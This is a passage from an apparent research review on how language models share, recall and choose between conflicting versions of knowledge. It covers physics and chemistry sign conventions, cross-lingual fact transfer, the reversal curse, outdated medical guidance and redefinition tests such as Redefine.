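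Howe and Wingate also tried an extra training objective that pushes the model's internal states for the same passage in different vocabularies closer together. It removed about 84% of the excess loss with eight vocabularies, 26% with four and none with two. With two vocabularies, comparing many more passages at a time removed about 43%.

The researchers have no definitive explanation for this pattern. Merging eight copies may free more capacity than merging two, and so bring a larger benefit in training. The pattern makes these results harder to apply to conventions, which often come in pairs. Most of the results also come from single training runs on passages only 64 tokens long.

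### What ordinary text adds

Disjoint vocabularies are a deliberately constructed worst case. Physics and chemistry textbooks in the same language, by contrast, share almost all their tokens, and words such as "gas", "heat" and "pressure" appear in similar sentences in both. A model can therefore use the same internal features for much of the subject without having to discover any correspondence between the two vocabularies.

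Howe and Wingate compared three training runs to find out how far models share what they learn between forms in real texts. One run used a single form of the data, one used two forms with an ordinary shared vocabulary, and one used the same two forms with disjoint vocabularies. The model is sharing if the shared-vocabulary run does about as well as the single-form run, and is not sharing if it does only as well as the disjoint run.

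Howe and Wingate applied this to English and Chinese Wikipedia with models of 87 to 620 million parameters. The shared run's loss was much closer to the disjoint run's, so the models kept the two languages almost entirely separate early in training. These models had seen little text for their size, and they make no claim about larger or longer-trained ones.

In their other case study, Howe and Wingate trained a model with 35 million parameters on invented facts about 15,000 people, written as biographies, question-answer pairs or both. Trained on biographies alone, the model recalled 83.8% of the facts when continuing a biography. Adding question-answer pairs reduced this to 51.5% when the two formats had separate vocabularies and 18.8% when they shared one, although the model answered almost every question correctly in all runs that included questions. Sharing a vocabulary did more harm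 than good here because the two formats interfered with each other. But they chose the number of people to exceed the small model's capacity, so the result shows what can happen when capacity runs out. That is less of a problem for a large model learning a well-known physical law.

Large models provide better evidence that shared tokens help. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, asked five models about local facts in many languages. After allowing for how well each model read each language, they found that accuracy was 12 to 13 percentage points higher when the question used the same script as the language the fact came from. Sharing a language family made no significant difference. Spanish and Indonesian are unrelated, but both use the Latin alphabet, so a name usually breaks into the same tokens in both.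 Spelling the name in its original script at the start of the model's reasoning raised accuracy by 2.1 points on questions that crossed scripts, compared with 0.5 points on the others. Failing to match the names explains part of the gap, but most of it remained after this change.

Natural text also presents the same idea in many different ways. In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) trained a small model on children's stories with added facts about invented categories. Repeating a fact in the same words made the model worse at adjusting it to circumstances. People make this kind of adjustment when they accept that aeroplanes are fast but not that an aeroplane with a broken engine is fast. A mixture of examples, exceptions and explanations worked better than repetition. A textbook author who works through several problems and mentions the other sign convention may therefore do more to help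 a model share knowledge between conventions than one who only restates the formula.

Shared tokens have a drawback for conventions that they don't have for ciphers. Howe and Wingate's copies never contradict each other, so a model can merge them completely without losing anything. With the first law, a model should share its knowledge of gases and heat across the two conventions but keep the two meanings of W separate. Merging everything would produce the kind of hybrid that gives 140 J.

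### Reciting a fact without being able to recall it

Larger models also have trouble using facts they have stored when a question differs from the text they learned them from. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They gave each model the article's text up to the answer and asked it either to continue the text or to answer a question about the missing part. They counted a fact as stored if the model succeeded on either task in more than half of its attempts.

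They then asked the model about the fact without showing it the article. Two questions followed the article's direction (where did Oasis play first?) and two reversed it (who played their first gig at the Boardwalk?). A fact counted as recalled only if the model answered all four correctly. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models of 2025, had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them when answering immediately. When they could write out their reasoning first, which developers call thinking, they still failed on 11–12%.

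Part of this gap comes from the scoring, since one success out of two is easier to achieve than four out of four. The article's text may also narrow down the answer enough for a good guess. But the scoring is the same for popular and obscure facts, and recall differed between them much more than encoding did. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-visited pages and 94.5% from the least-visited. Of the encoded facts, it recalled 84.6% and 63.3%, respectively.

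Calderon and colleagues compared questions that closely followed the article's phrasing with natural rewordings and found no significant difference in any of 104 tests, so wording does not explain the failures. Recall seems to depend on how much of the original context the prompt restores and on the direction in which it asks about the fact. Thinking may help by restoring some of that context. In models designed for thinking, it recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and far fewer of those they had not encoded.

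Calderon and colleagues could not inspect the training data, so they inferred from behaviour that a model had stored a fact. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using the OLMo 2 models, whose developers published the training text. For rare facts in that text, probes of the internal states scored 84%, while the models' own answers scored 54%. The gap narrowed in larger models. The two scores measure different things, so the gap does not show how many facts the models stored but failed to give, but it is consistent with the behavioural evidence.

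### Facts from a single language

In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can use a fact in one language when they probably learned it only in another. They chose Wikipedia articles that existed in just one of twelve languages, wrote 384 questions about them and translated each question into the other eleven. For example, German speakers know Tobias Meister as the voice of Brad Pitt in dubbed films, but few people write about this in Korean. When the best models of early 2025 answered a question correctly in its original language, they also answered it correctly in another language about two thirds of the time. The rate for individual language pairs ranged from 23.5% for Portuguese facts in Japanese to 100% for German facts in Indonesian.

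Newer models are better than older ones at transferring reasoning but not at transferring facts. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, compared 20 models using a score that adjusts for how often each model succeeds in the original language. A score of 0.8 means that if a model always answers a question correctly in the original language, it answers correctly about 80% of the time in other languages. The median score rose from 0.90 in older models to 0.97 in newer ones for school mathematics, and from 0.75 to 0.93 for academic questions that require reasoning. They found no such progress on Goldman's facts. A difference in script lowered the score on those facts from 0.79 to 0.62 but had almost no effect in mathematics.

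When a model fails to transfer a fact between languages, the fact is often still in its weights. Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash hints that didn't contain the answer. Telling it which language a fact came from raised its transfer rate from 62% to 70%, and adding the title of the original article raised it to 76%.

A model can also supply such a hint itself. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) told models to consider where a fact probably came from, choose a language, reason in it and translate the answer back. This raised accuracy on questions about facts from another language by 15 percentage points, compared with 6 points for reasoning in the language of the question and 9 for reasoning in English. Since all three methods let the model reason before answering, most of the gain must come from the choice of language.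 The method worked equally well on facts that Wikipedia covers in every language tested, so a model may reach a fact more easily through another language even when the question's language also contains it.

### The reversal curse

In 2023 Berglund and colleagues described the best-known failure of this kind, which they called the reversal curse. A model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often could not answer questions that required going from B to A. For example, a model trained on the invented fact that Daphne Barrington directed the film *A Journey Through Time* could say what Barrington had directed but could not name the film's director.

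Word order seems to matter more than logic. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which training on both orders nearly eliminated the difference, and attributes the reversal curse to left-to-right training rather than to difficulty with inverse relations. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that some supposed reversals are invalid. For example, "Every whale is a mammal" does not imply that every mammal is a whale, so it is not an error if a model doesn't make that inference.

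Whether a model still shows the reversal curse depends on how it learned the fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models on many facts in both directions but withheld the reverse of some. With ordinary next-token training, the models answered almost none of the questions that tested the withheld reversals. Widely used models do much better on real facts, presumably because people write about most of these facts in both directions. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 83% of encoded facts in the direct order and 74% in reverse, and that thinking reduced the gap from 9 points to 2.

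Developers can also change the training. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a model to reproduce a full sentence after seeing a copy with some words hidden. This raised its accuracy on reversed questions about the fictional celebrities from near zero to 45%. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports success from only adding to the training data.

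The hidden-word method seems to give the model separate entries for a fact and its reverse, rather than a single fact it can use in either direction. Coda-Forno and colleagues drew this conclusion because the two were far apart in the model's internal states, and a simple classifier could not distinguish the step between them from a step to an unrelated fact. The classifier could find only linear relationships, so a more complicated link between the entries remains possible.

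In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, Calderon and Yona (2026) interpret the reversal curse more optimistically, as a problem of recall rather than missing knowledge, because models answer reversed questions at least as accurately as direct ones when the questions are multiple-choice. But if the choices include Oasis, the model can go from Oasis to the Boardwalk, the direction in which it learned the fact. It could therefore answer correctly even if it stored the fact in only that direction.

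### A convention learned from one community

None of these experiments tested a convention, but they suggest when a model would fail to use in one community's convention what it learned in another's. Failure is unlikely for the first law itself, because both forms appear in thousands of texts. It is more likely for a specialized formula that engineers always write with work output as positive. A model might complete that formula correctly in an engineering text but fail to produce it when a chemist asks for the same relationship. Converting the formula to the chemist's sign convention would probably be easy, since current models transfer reasoning well. Recalling it from a question that resembles chemistry is harder. Naming the community the formula comes from might help, as naming the source language does.

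Converting correctly between the two sign conventions also doesn't show that a model stores the physics only once. Howe and Wingate's models translated almost perfectly between vocabularies that they had not merged. To test whether a model shares knowledge between conventions, a researcher would have to teach it something new in one convention and check whether the model can use it in the other.

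A fact learned in one form may be missing from another form, or it may compete with a different version there. No Korean answer competes with the German one when a model is asked in Korean about Brad Pitt's German voice, but a chemist's question about work already has an answer in chemistry's own convention. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, tested both situations by giving eight models two documents in different languages. When only one document contained the answer, the commercial models generally used it whatever the language of the question. When the documents disagreed, the models strongly favoured the one in the language of the question. This is only indirect evidence about stored conventions, because the information was in the prompt rather than the weights. If stored versions behave similarly, a model would be more likely to give a chemist a physics result that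 has no counterpart in chemistry than one that chemists write with the opposite sign.

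## Which version does a model use when the prompt does not say?

Suppose that someone tells a language model that an expanding gas has done 40 J of work on a piston and asks for the value of W, without mentioning physics or chemistry. In some of the model's training texts the answer is +40 J, and in others it is −40 J. Whichever one the model gives is its default. We can describe how a default arises by imagining that the model weighs up which version applies and then answers within that version:

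P(answer | prompt) = Σ_v P(v | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, v)

Here v is a version, P(v | prompt) is the weight of that version given the prompt, and P(answer | prompt, v) is the probability of the answer if that version applies. The symbol Σ_v means the sum of the products over all versions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the physics convention a weight of 0.7 and the chemistry convention a weight of 0.3, and that each convention fully determines the answer. The model then answers +40 J with probability 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, and −40 J with probability 0.3. If the question also gave the heat and asked for the change in internal energy, both conventions would lead to the same answer, and the probability of a correct answer would be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1. The weights can therefore be inferred only from questions on which the conventions disagree.

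A cue in the prompt changes the weights. Suppose the question mentions a flask, and the word "flask" is nine times as likely in a chemistry text as in a physics text. We apply Bayes' rule by multiplying each weight by the relative likelihood of the cue, which gives 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for physics and 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 for chemistry. Dividing by the total, 3.4, gives new weights of about 0.21 for physics and 0.79 for chemistry.

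Software can sample an answer according to these probabilities or always take the most likely one (greedy decoding). With greedy decoding, the model answers +40 J every time without the flask and −40 J every time with it. Even without the flask, chemistry has a weight of 0.3, so about 30 of 100 sampled answers would be −40 J. A researcher who saw only the greedy answers might wrongly conclude that the model had stored only the physics convention until one word overturned it. Greedy decoding can also hide the effect of a cue. A word only twice as likely in chemistry texts would change the weights to 0.54 for physics and 0.46 for chemistry, but the greedy answer would still be +40 J.

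The formula is an idealization. A transformer's design does not require it to represent versions separately, and the formula's weights need not equal each version's share of the training text. Every term in the sum is an answer that fits a single version, so the formula describes a model badly when the model mixes versions, for example by combining the chemist's form of the first law with the physicist's sign.

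### Inferring the version from the source

There is some evidence that models do something like this. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that a model learns which kinds of source produce which claims, infers the kind of source from the prompt, and continues as that kind of source would. They tested this by training small transformers on made-up arithmetic operators, each with two interpretations. For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 under one interpretation (addition) and 1 under the other (subtraction). Each training equation began with a token that named its source.

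Some sources used the "true" interpretation of each operator at least 80% of the time, and others at most 20%. The researchers chose at random which interpretation to call true. So although they present the experiment as a study of truthfulness, it applies just as well to conventions, because two communities were using the same symbol with different meanings.

Joshi and colleagues showed the model four more sources that used only three of the four operators, then tested it on the fourth operator. The model favoured the true interpretation for sources that had used the true interpretations of the other three, and the false interpretation for sources that had used the false ones. When the training sources did not fall into such groups, the model's choices followed no clear pattern. A model might similarly use an author's other notation to infer which sign of W the author will use.

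The model also seemed to compute the answer under each version before selecting one. Joshi and colleagues trained probes on its internal state just before the answer. The probes recovered the true answer in 92–100% of cases and the false answer in 79–96%, whichever kind of source the equation named. They recovered the result of an unrelated operation less than half the time. Probes alone cannot prove that the model computed both answers and then selected one.

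The evidence from a full-sized model is less clear. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca, an early chatbot model, on true answers to questions that many people get wrong. On unrelated questions from the same test, the share of answers the researchers judged true rose from 32% to 58%. Fine-tuning on false answers reduced it to 7%. The facts in the training answers could hardly have helped with unrelated questions, so the training may have led the model to favour reliable sources over unreliable ones. But the researchers point out that "no" is often the right answer in this test, and the model could have learned to say no more often instead. On a different set of misconceptions, true answers rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

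### What training does with contradictory data

If a model infers its version from the prompt, the training data should determine the weight it initially gives each version. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, examined whether correct versions have an advantage. He trained transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one in the same format. In one set of training data, the errors were random, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. In another, they came from a false rule applied to every problem of the same type, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

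In an earlier version of the paper, Krestnikov measured the preference for correct solutions by comparing each one with a single wrong solution and counting how often the correct one was more probable. The revised version explains why this overstates the preference. Suppose that an error can take ten forms. A model that merely reproduces the training frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.05. The correct solution wins every comparison, even though the model is as likely to be wrong as right. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that his error generator could have produced:

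share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ_i P(wrong_i))

In the example, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05) = 50%, which correctly indicates no preference. The table compares the two measures on the main training data.

| Model size (parameters) | Random errors: correct solution wins the pairwise comparison | Random errors: share of the correct solution | False rule: share of the correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
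| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the model gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability against random errors, and a second set of training data gave nearly the same figure. This preference is real but much smaller than the pairwise result suggests. Smaller models scatter probability over solutions that never appeared in training, which lowers the correct solution's share, so their low shares do not mean that they preferred errors. On a related set of problems, a model with 3.5 million parameters gave the correct solution only 64.1% of the probability even when its training data contained no errors.

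The correct solution gained no advantage against the false rules in the main experiments. Its share was slightly below 50%, largely because the wrong solutions were a little shorter and shorter texts tend to be more probable. Among solutions of equal length, its share was 49.3% in the largest of these models. Krestnikov found the same contrast in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters, where the correct solution's share was 54–57% against random errors and 49–51% against a false rule.

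The one exception was an experiment in which the false rule added a fixed number to the first multiplication in each problem and left the rest of the working correct. The correct solution had 55.6% of the probability at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation. One guess is that a rule that applies to only some multiplications is harder to learn than one that always applies.

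Krestnikov also withdrew his earlier explanation that training favours correct solutions because they are easier to compress. He had based it partly on a jump in pairwise accuracy from 47% to 79% when he replaced one false rule with two. The new measure stayed at 48%, so the jump came entirely from splitting the wrong answers' probability between two forms.

For a model in training, the chemist's sign convention is as regular as the physicist's. These results suggest that with equal amounts of text from each, neither would gain much of an advantage, but that frequency matters a great deal when the amounts are unequal. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model gave the false solution a higher probability than the correct one on 72% of problems. When 80% followed it, the model did so on 90%. Pairwise comparison is fair here because the rule allows only one wrong solution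 per problem. The percentages are shares of problems, not the weights in the mixture formula. A model that matched the training frequencies exactly would rank the more common version first on every problem. The models were small and trained on a narrow kind of text, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones.

### Style and agreement with other texts

The weight a model gives a version depends on the texts the version appears in as well as how often it appears. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each of them two contradictory biographies in different styles. One might be written like a newspaper article and the other like a novel, with a different birthplace, university and employer. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on equal numbers of both and compared the probabilities it gave to the conflicting facts.

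The model favoured the newspaper's fact over the novel's 64% of the time and over a social media post's 61% of the time. It favoured newspapers and scientific reports equally. It favoured correctly spelled biographies over badly spelled ones 60% of the time. These preferences are modest, since 50% would mean no preference. Krestnikov's objection to pairwise comparison does not apply, because each side of the comparison contains one fact of the same kind. Matching styles between the test and the biography doesn't explain the result, because the model still favoured the newspaper's facts 65% of the time when the test sentences imitated a novel.

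Li and colleagues suspected that models favour formal text because it usually agrees with the rest of the training data. To test this, they began biographies with the names of invented newspapers, divided into two groups. For some people, they added biographies without a named source that mostly agreed with the first group. The model then favoured the first group's facts about other people too, even without such support. This happened even when the groups differed only in whether a volume number was above or below 1,000. The preference for newspaper style disappeared when additional biographies supported newspapers and novels equally, and it reversed when they supported novels nine times as often.

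Li and colleagues changed only the fine-tuning data, so they showed how such a preference can arise but not that it arose this way in the original training. If it did, the model would give less weight to any kind of text that often disagrees with the rest. That is sensible when the disagreement is about a fact such as someone's birthplace, but it would also reduce the weight of a small community's convention, which is no less correct for being rare. Formality matters less for the first law, since physics and chemistry textbooks are both formal. It could matter more where a textbook's simplified model competes with an informal explanation on a forum.

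In real text, a formal style and agreement with other sources usually go together. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) separates them in newer models by giving a model conflicting estimates from several sources and varying how one source presents its estimate independently of how many others agree with it. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that when sources in the prompt contradict each other, models consistently favour the ones with more credible reputations. The sources that models name as trustworthy when asked directly differ considerably from the ones they follow, which is a reason to study a model's defaults through its answers rather than by asking about them. However, both designs put the conflict in the prompt, so neither shows how a model weighs sources while it is learning from them.

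### When a local definition is missing

Sometimes the model could not have learned the right version. Many contracts, manuals and online communities give familiar words a special meaning and define it in only one place. A user may give the model a passage that uses such a word without the passage that defines it. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, describe a distribution agreement that requires the distributor to report unauthorized use of the "Trademarks". Elsewhere, the contract limits this term to the names listed in an exhibit. A model that had not seen the definition wrongly concluded that the distributor must also report misuse of a similar name not on the list.

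To control which words had special meanings, Wu and Xiao invented the vocabulary of a trading desk and a restaurant group. They asked models multiple-choice questions about passages that used this vocabulary, without giving the definitions. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 44% of the questions wrong when the passage used a common word with a new meaning, 25% when the word was invented and 15% when a common word had its usual meaning. GPT-6 Astra made fewer mistakes, but the order was the same, at 37%, 13% and 4%. A model has to rely on the passage to interpret an invented word, but it already has a default meaning for a familiar one, and the passage may contain nothing that contradicts that meaning.

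Asking again often did not help. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave a wrong greedy answer to 229 of 761 questions. Wu and Xiao then sampled ten more answers to each question, and on 93 of the 229 (41%), all ten repeated the same wrong answer. The majority answer was still wrong on 142 of the 229. For common words with a new meaning, 65% of the errors remained after the majority vote, compared with 43% for common words with their usual meaning.

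The models' confidence was little help in spotting errors either. Wu and Xiao scored several signals by the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, disagreement among the ten samples and the model's stated confidence both scored 0.62. For common words with a new meaning, the scores fell to 0.56 for disagreement and 0.46 for stated confidence. An overseer who checked only the doubtful answers would have missed many of the errors.

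Wu and Xiao found that the confidence reported by Jev, a model designed to report its own confidence, was more informative when Jev had the definition. Without a definition, its score was 0.64 on both the invented vocabulary and contracts. With an explanation based on the source, the score rose to 0.82 on the invented vocabulary and 0.87 on contracts. The explanation also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the comparison does not prove that its confidence became more accurate. The pattern makes sense if confidence mostly reflects how well an answer fits one reading of the word and depends little on whether that reading is right. In the mixture formula, a model can be sure of the answer within a version without having good grounds for choosing that version.

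Giving DeepSeek V4 Flash the source's definition raised its accuracy on the 761 questions from 70% to 97%, correcting 209 answers and making 6 correct ones wrong. Wu and Xiao also told the model the field but not the source, had it explain each word, and then had it answer with that explanation in the prompt. Accuracy was 71%, because the explanation corrected 86 answers but made 79 correct ones wrong. Asking a model to define its terms before it answers may therefore only make it state the meaning it would have assumed anyway.

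Definitions helped less with real contracts. Accuracy rose from 79% to 84%, because the definitions corrected 163 answers but made 83 correct answers wrong. About half of the original errors remained. A single definition is not always enough, since some definitions refer to other parts of a contract, such as an exhibit that is missing. The next section covers how well models follow a meaning stated in the prompt.

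Some of the recorded errors may also come from faults in the test, because a language model drafted the questions and the answer keys. When two other models checked 20 questions from each collection against the sources, both supported the key on 18 of the questions about invented vocabulary and 13 of those about contracts. In two smaller collections, both supported the key on only 3 of the questions about online communities and 5 of those about a cryptocurrency exchange's documentation. One of the researchers then reviewed 27 questions, mostly disputed ones, and found that 14 were invalid or lacked support in the source. Removing these 14 did not change the count of 93 repeated errors, but most of the keys have not been reviewed. The results for the invented vocabulary are the most reliable. Wu and Xiao do not estimate how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

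Sampling cannot bring out the intended meaning in these cases, because the researchers have just invented it and the model has no stored version of it. By contrast, the model has stored both conventions for the sign of W, so sampling should reveal the less common one unless its weight is very small. With a weight of 0.3, the chance that ten samples all miss it is about 3% (0.7^10). With a weight of 0.05, the chance is about 60%. Ten identical answers are therefore weak evidence that a model knows only one version.

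### Medical guidance that depends on the year and the country

Researchers can use medical guidance to study versions that were probably in a model's training data. Organizations publish new guidance when the evidence changes, but the old guidance remains online, and doctors in different countries follow different rules. A patient who asks about a treatment rarely mentions the year and may not mention the country.

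*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) introduced MedChangeQA, a set of 512 medical questions for which the conclusion of a systematic review had changed. For example, a 2011 review found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but a 2019 review concluded that they may help. The researchers asked eight models, released between 2023 and early 2025, whether the evidence supported each claim, refuted it or was insufficient. The models gave the outdated verdict on 32–41% of the questions.

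MedChangeQA shows that these models did not reliably know the current verdict, but it provides little evidence that they defaulted to the old one. With three possible verdicts, random guessing would produce the outdated one a third of the time. Six of the eight models matched the old verdicts slightly better than the new ones, and the other two did the opposite.

Vladika and colleagues also suggest why old guidance might have an advantage. They searched the published training data of OLMo 2, one of the eight models, for the titles of the reviews. Older reviews generally appeared more often than newer ones because they had had longer to spread across the web. Together with Krestnikov's results on frequency, this makes a bias towards old versions plausible. Vladika and colleagues did not test whether the more frequent reviews were the ones that influenced the answers.

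A larger test by Guan, Jin and colleagues, *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), found that models choose current guidance more often than outdated guidance. Its 721 multiple-choice questions covered recommendations that had changed between two editions of the same guideline. The options included the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible alternatives and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15% of the time. For Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, the figures were 55% and 25%.

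The models were less accurate on recommendations from more recent guidelines. The decline was gradual, with no sharp drop at the date when a model's training data ended. Guan and colleagues suggest that this is because newer guidance has appeared in fewer texts. If so, a user can infer little from that date about which edition a model will follow, because a guideline published a year before it may still have appeared in far fewer texts than the one it replaced.

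These questions named the year of the guideline, so Guan and colleagues could also test whether changing the year changed the answer. When they asked for the older edition's recommendation, accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its level for the current edition. They suggest that training may cause models to forget old guidance. But accuracy would also fall if the models had stored the old recommendation and the year was too weak a cue to select it. Giving GPT-5 tools to search the medical literature raised its accuracy on the older editions by at most 14 percentage points, to 52%. In one failure the researchers examined, the tools had found the right guideline along with documents that apparently conflicted with it.

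In a finer test, Guan and colleagues varied the year from 2000 to 2026 and checked each time whether the model agreed with the old recommendation and whether it agreed with the new one. A model that tracked the change would switch its answers in the year of the new edition. GPT-5 did this for only 4% of the recommendations. For 13%, it endorsed the new recommendation and rejected the old one in every year, including years before the new one existed. For 78%, its answers changed between years with no recognizable pattern. This classification is strict, since a few slips among the 54 answers could disrupt a pattern. Even so, Guan and colleagues show that agreeing with current guidance doesn't mean a model knows when that guidance took effect.

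A model may also agree with two incompatible recommendations when a researcher asks about them separately. In *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) paired 195 current recommendations on HIV and diabetes with contradictory ones, and put both into descriptions of patients. GPT-4o endorsed the current advice 90% of the time but rejected the contradictory advice only 40% of the time. The researchers call the contradictory advice outdated, but they wrote it themselves, so it may never have appeared in a real guideline. GPT-4o may therefore have been agreeing with whatever the prompt proposed, rather than drawing on two stored versions. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the model has to choose between the versions.

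Defaults also favour particular countries. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, compared the US and International editions of a reference work for doctors and wrote 731 descriptions of patients for whom the editions recommend different care. They asked seven of Google's Gemini models for a management plan, naming the region in the prompt. The models followed the US edition's recommendations 11.1 percentage points more often than the International edition's, probably because their training data contained more American medical text.

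Some of this gap may have other causes. When Bergamaschi and colleagues put the correct regional edition in the prompt, adherence to International guidance rose by 18.9 points on average, but a gap of 5.4 points remained. The models may still have leaned toward US guidance, or the International recommendations may be harder to apply. Letting the models search the web raised International scores by 4.2 points and left US scores almost unchanged, which suggests that their training had already covered much of what a search could find about American care.

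A second set of 630 scenarios covered recommendations that had recently changed. The models followed the updated guidance 71% of the time without help, and many of their errors came from following the old version. Web search raised that rate by 4.6 points, and giving the models the updated guideline raised it by 15. A language model graded all the plans, but its four-level ratings exactly matched physicians' ratings in 89% of the 200 cases the researchers checked.

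Bergamaschi and colleagues report that some errors on International cases mix two countries' conventions. Given the region in the prompt, a model may use British terms, such as 999 for the emergency number or Hartmann's solution for an intravenous fluid, but still apply diagnostic or treatment criteria more typical of the United States. A doctor in Britain could easily assume from the familiar terms that the plan follows British guidance.

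## Does a model follow a convention that the prompt states?

A user can state the convention instead of depending on a model's default, for example by writing "count the work done by the gas as positive" before asking for W. The model then has to follow the prompt even if most of its training text used the opposite sign. Experiments published in 2023 suggested that models were bad at this and that larger ones were worse. The best models of late 2026 almost always apply a simple definition correctly, but they sometimes return to a familiar convention at the end of a long calculation.

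### Redefining π

The best-known early test comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the eleven winning tasks. In one of them, Redefine, each prompt redefines a familiar symbol or word and includes a simple question about it. A typical prompt is "Redefine π as 462", followed by a question about the first digit of π. The model has to choose between 4, the intended answer under the new definition, and 3, which fits the usual one. People who checked a sample of the items always agreed with the intended answer.

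McKenzie and colleagues tested several series of models, each covering a range of sizes. In every series, the largest model was less accurate than the smallest. All the smallest models scored above chance, but more than half of the largest scored at or below it. The researchers think larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt.

Bayes' rule shows how this could happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model gives the usual meaning of π a weight of 0.999 and the new meaning 0.001, and that the sentence "Redefine π as 462" is 1,000 times as likely if the new meaning applies. Multiplying 0.001 by 1,000 gives 1 for the new meaning, against 0.999 for the usual one, so each ends up with about half the total weight. A larger model trained on more text might start with a weight of only 0.0001 for the new meaning, and the same sentence would raise it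 to about 0.09. The larger model would do better if it treated the instruction as stronger evidence. If the sentence were a million times as likely under the new meaning, that meaning's weight would rise to about 0.99.

Most of the models in the contest had no training in following instructions, but this may not fully explain their failures, because such training did not always help. On a related task, where models had to repeat a sentence without correcting its spelling mistake, increasing model size hurt performance more in two series that developers had fine-tuned using human ratings. The small models' success on Redefine does not necessarily show that they understood the question, since a model that doesn't understand it may choose 4 simply because the prompt has just mentioned 462.

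*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) reports a similar effect in computer code. In Python, "len" measures the length of something and "print" displays it. The researchers began a prompt with a line that swapped the two names, so the correct way to display a length became len(print(x)). Large models preferred the usual print(len(x)), which was now wrong.

In 2025, other researchers extended the idea to fifteen constants and sixteen units, with questions of increasing difficulty. When they gave constants absurd values and asked for the first digit, the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, never answered with the usual value. But when they swapped constants of very different sizes, such as π and Planck's constant, and asked questions that took several steps, it still gave the usual answer to 8 of 15 questions. The 70-billion-parameter model did so for 5 and the 8-billion-parameter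 model for 3.

Some of the harder questions do not test a convention in the sense used here. One asked for the Earth's surface area after a redefinition of π, and the researchers counted the usual answer as a failure. But giving the symbol π a new value does not change the size of the Earth; it only makes 4πr² the wrong formula for the area of a sphere. A model that gives the usual area may have ignored the redefinition or understood that it concerned only the symbol.

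### The same items in 2026

Wu and Xiao, discussed in the previous section, also tested three current models on all 1,244 Redefine items. GPT-6 Astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0%. When the researchers removed the redefinition, both GPT models used the usual meaning on about 98% of the items, so the redefinition must have caused them to switch.

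A model can have a strong memory of the usual meaning and still use another. GPT-6 Astra evidently has that memory, but it uses the prompt's meaning on all but two or three items. The earlier trend held for the models of the time, but extending it to larger models would have given the opposite of the actual result.

The rerun does not show what caused the difference, because the three models vary in size, data and training method. It also does not show that all current models have the ability, since DeepSeek's 63% is closer to the 50% expected from guessing between two options than to the other two scores. The items have been public since at least 2023, so later models may have been trained on them, although any such exposure evidently did not help DeepSeek much.

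Skill in a technical subject is not enough either. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 92% of the problems in QFT-Bench, which Liu and colleagues published in October 2026. The benchmark tests quantum field theory, the mathematical framework physicists use to describe particles and their interactions, and its problems range from difficult graduate exercises to early research questions. Liu and colleagues let the models reason at length before answering, which may explain part of the contrast with Redefine.

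### Returning to a familiar convention

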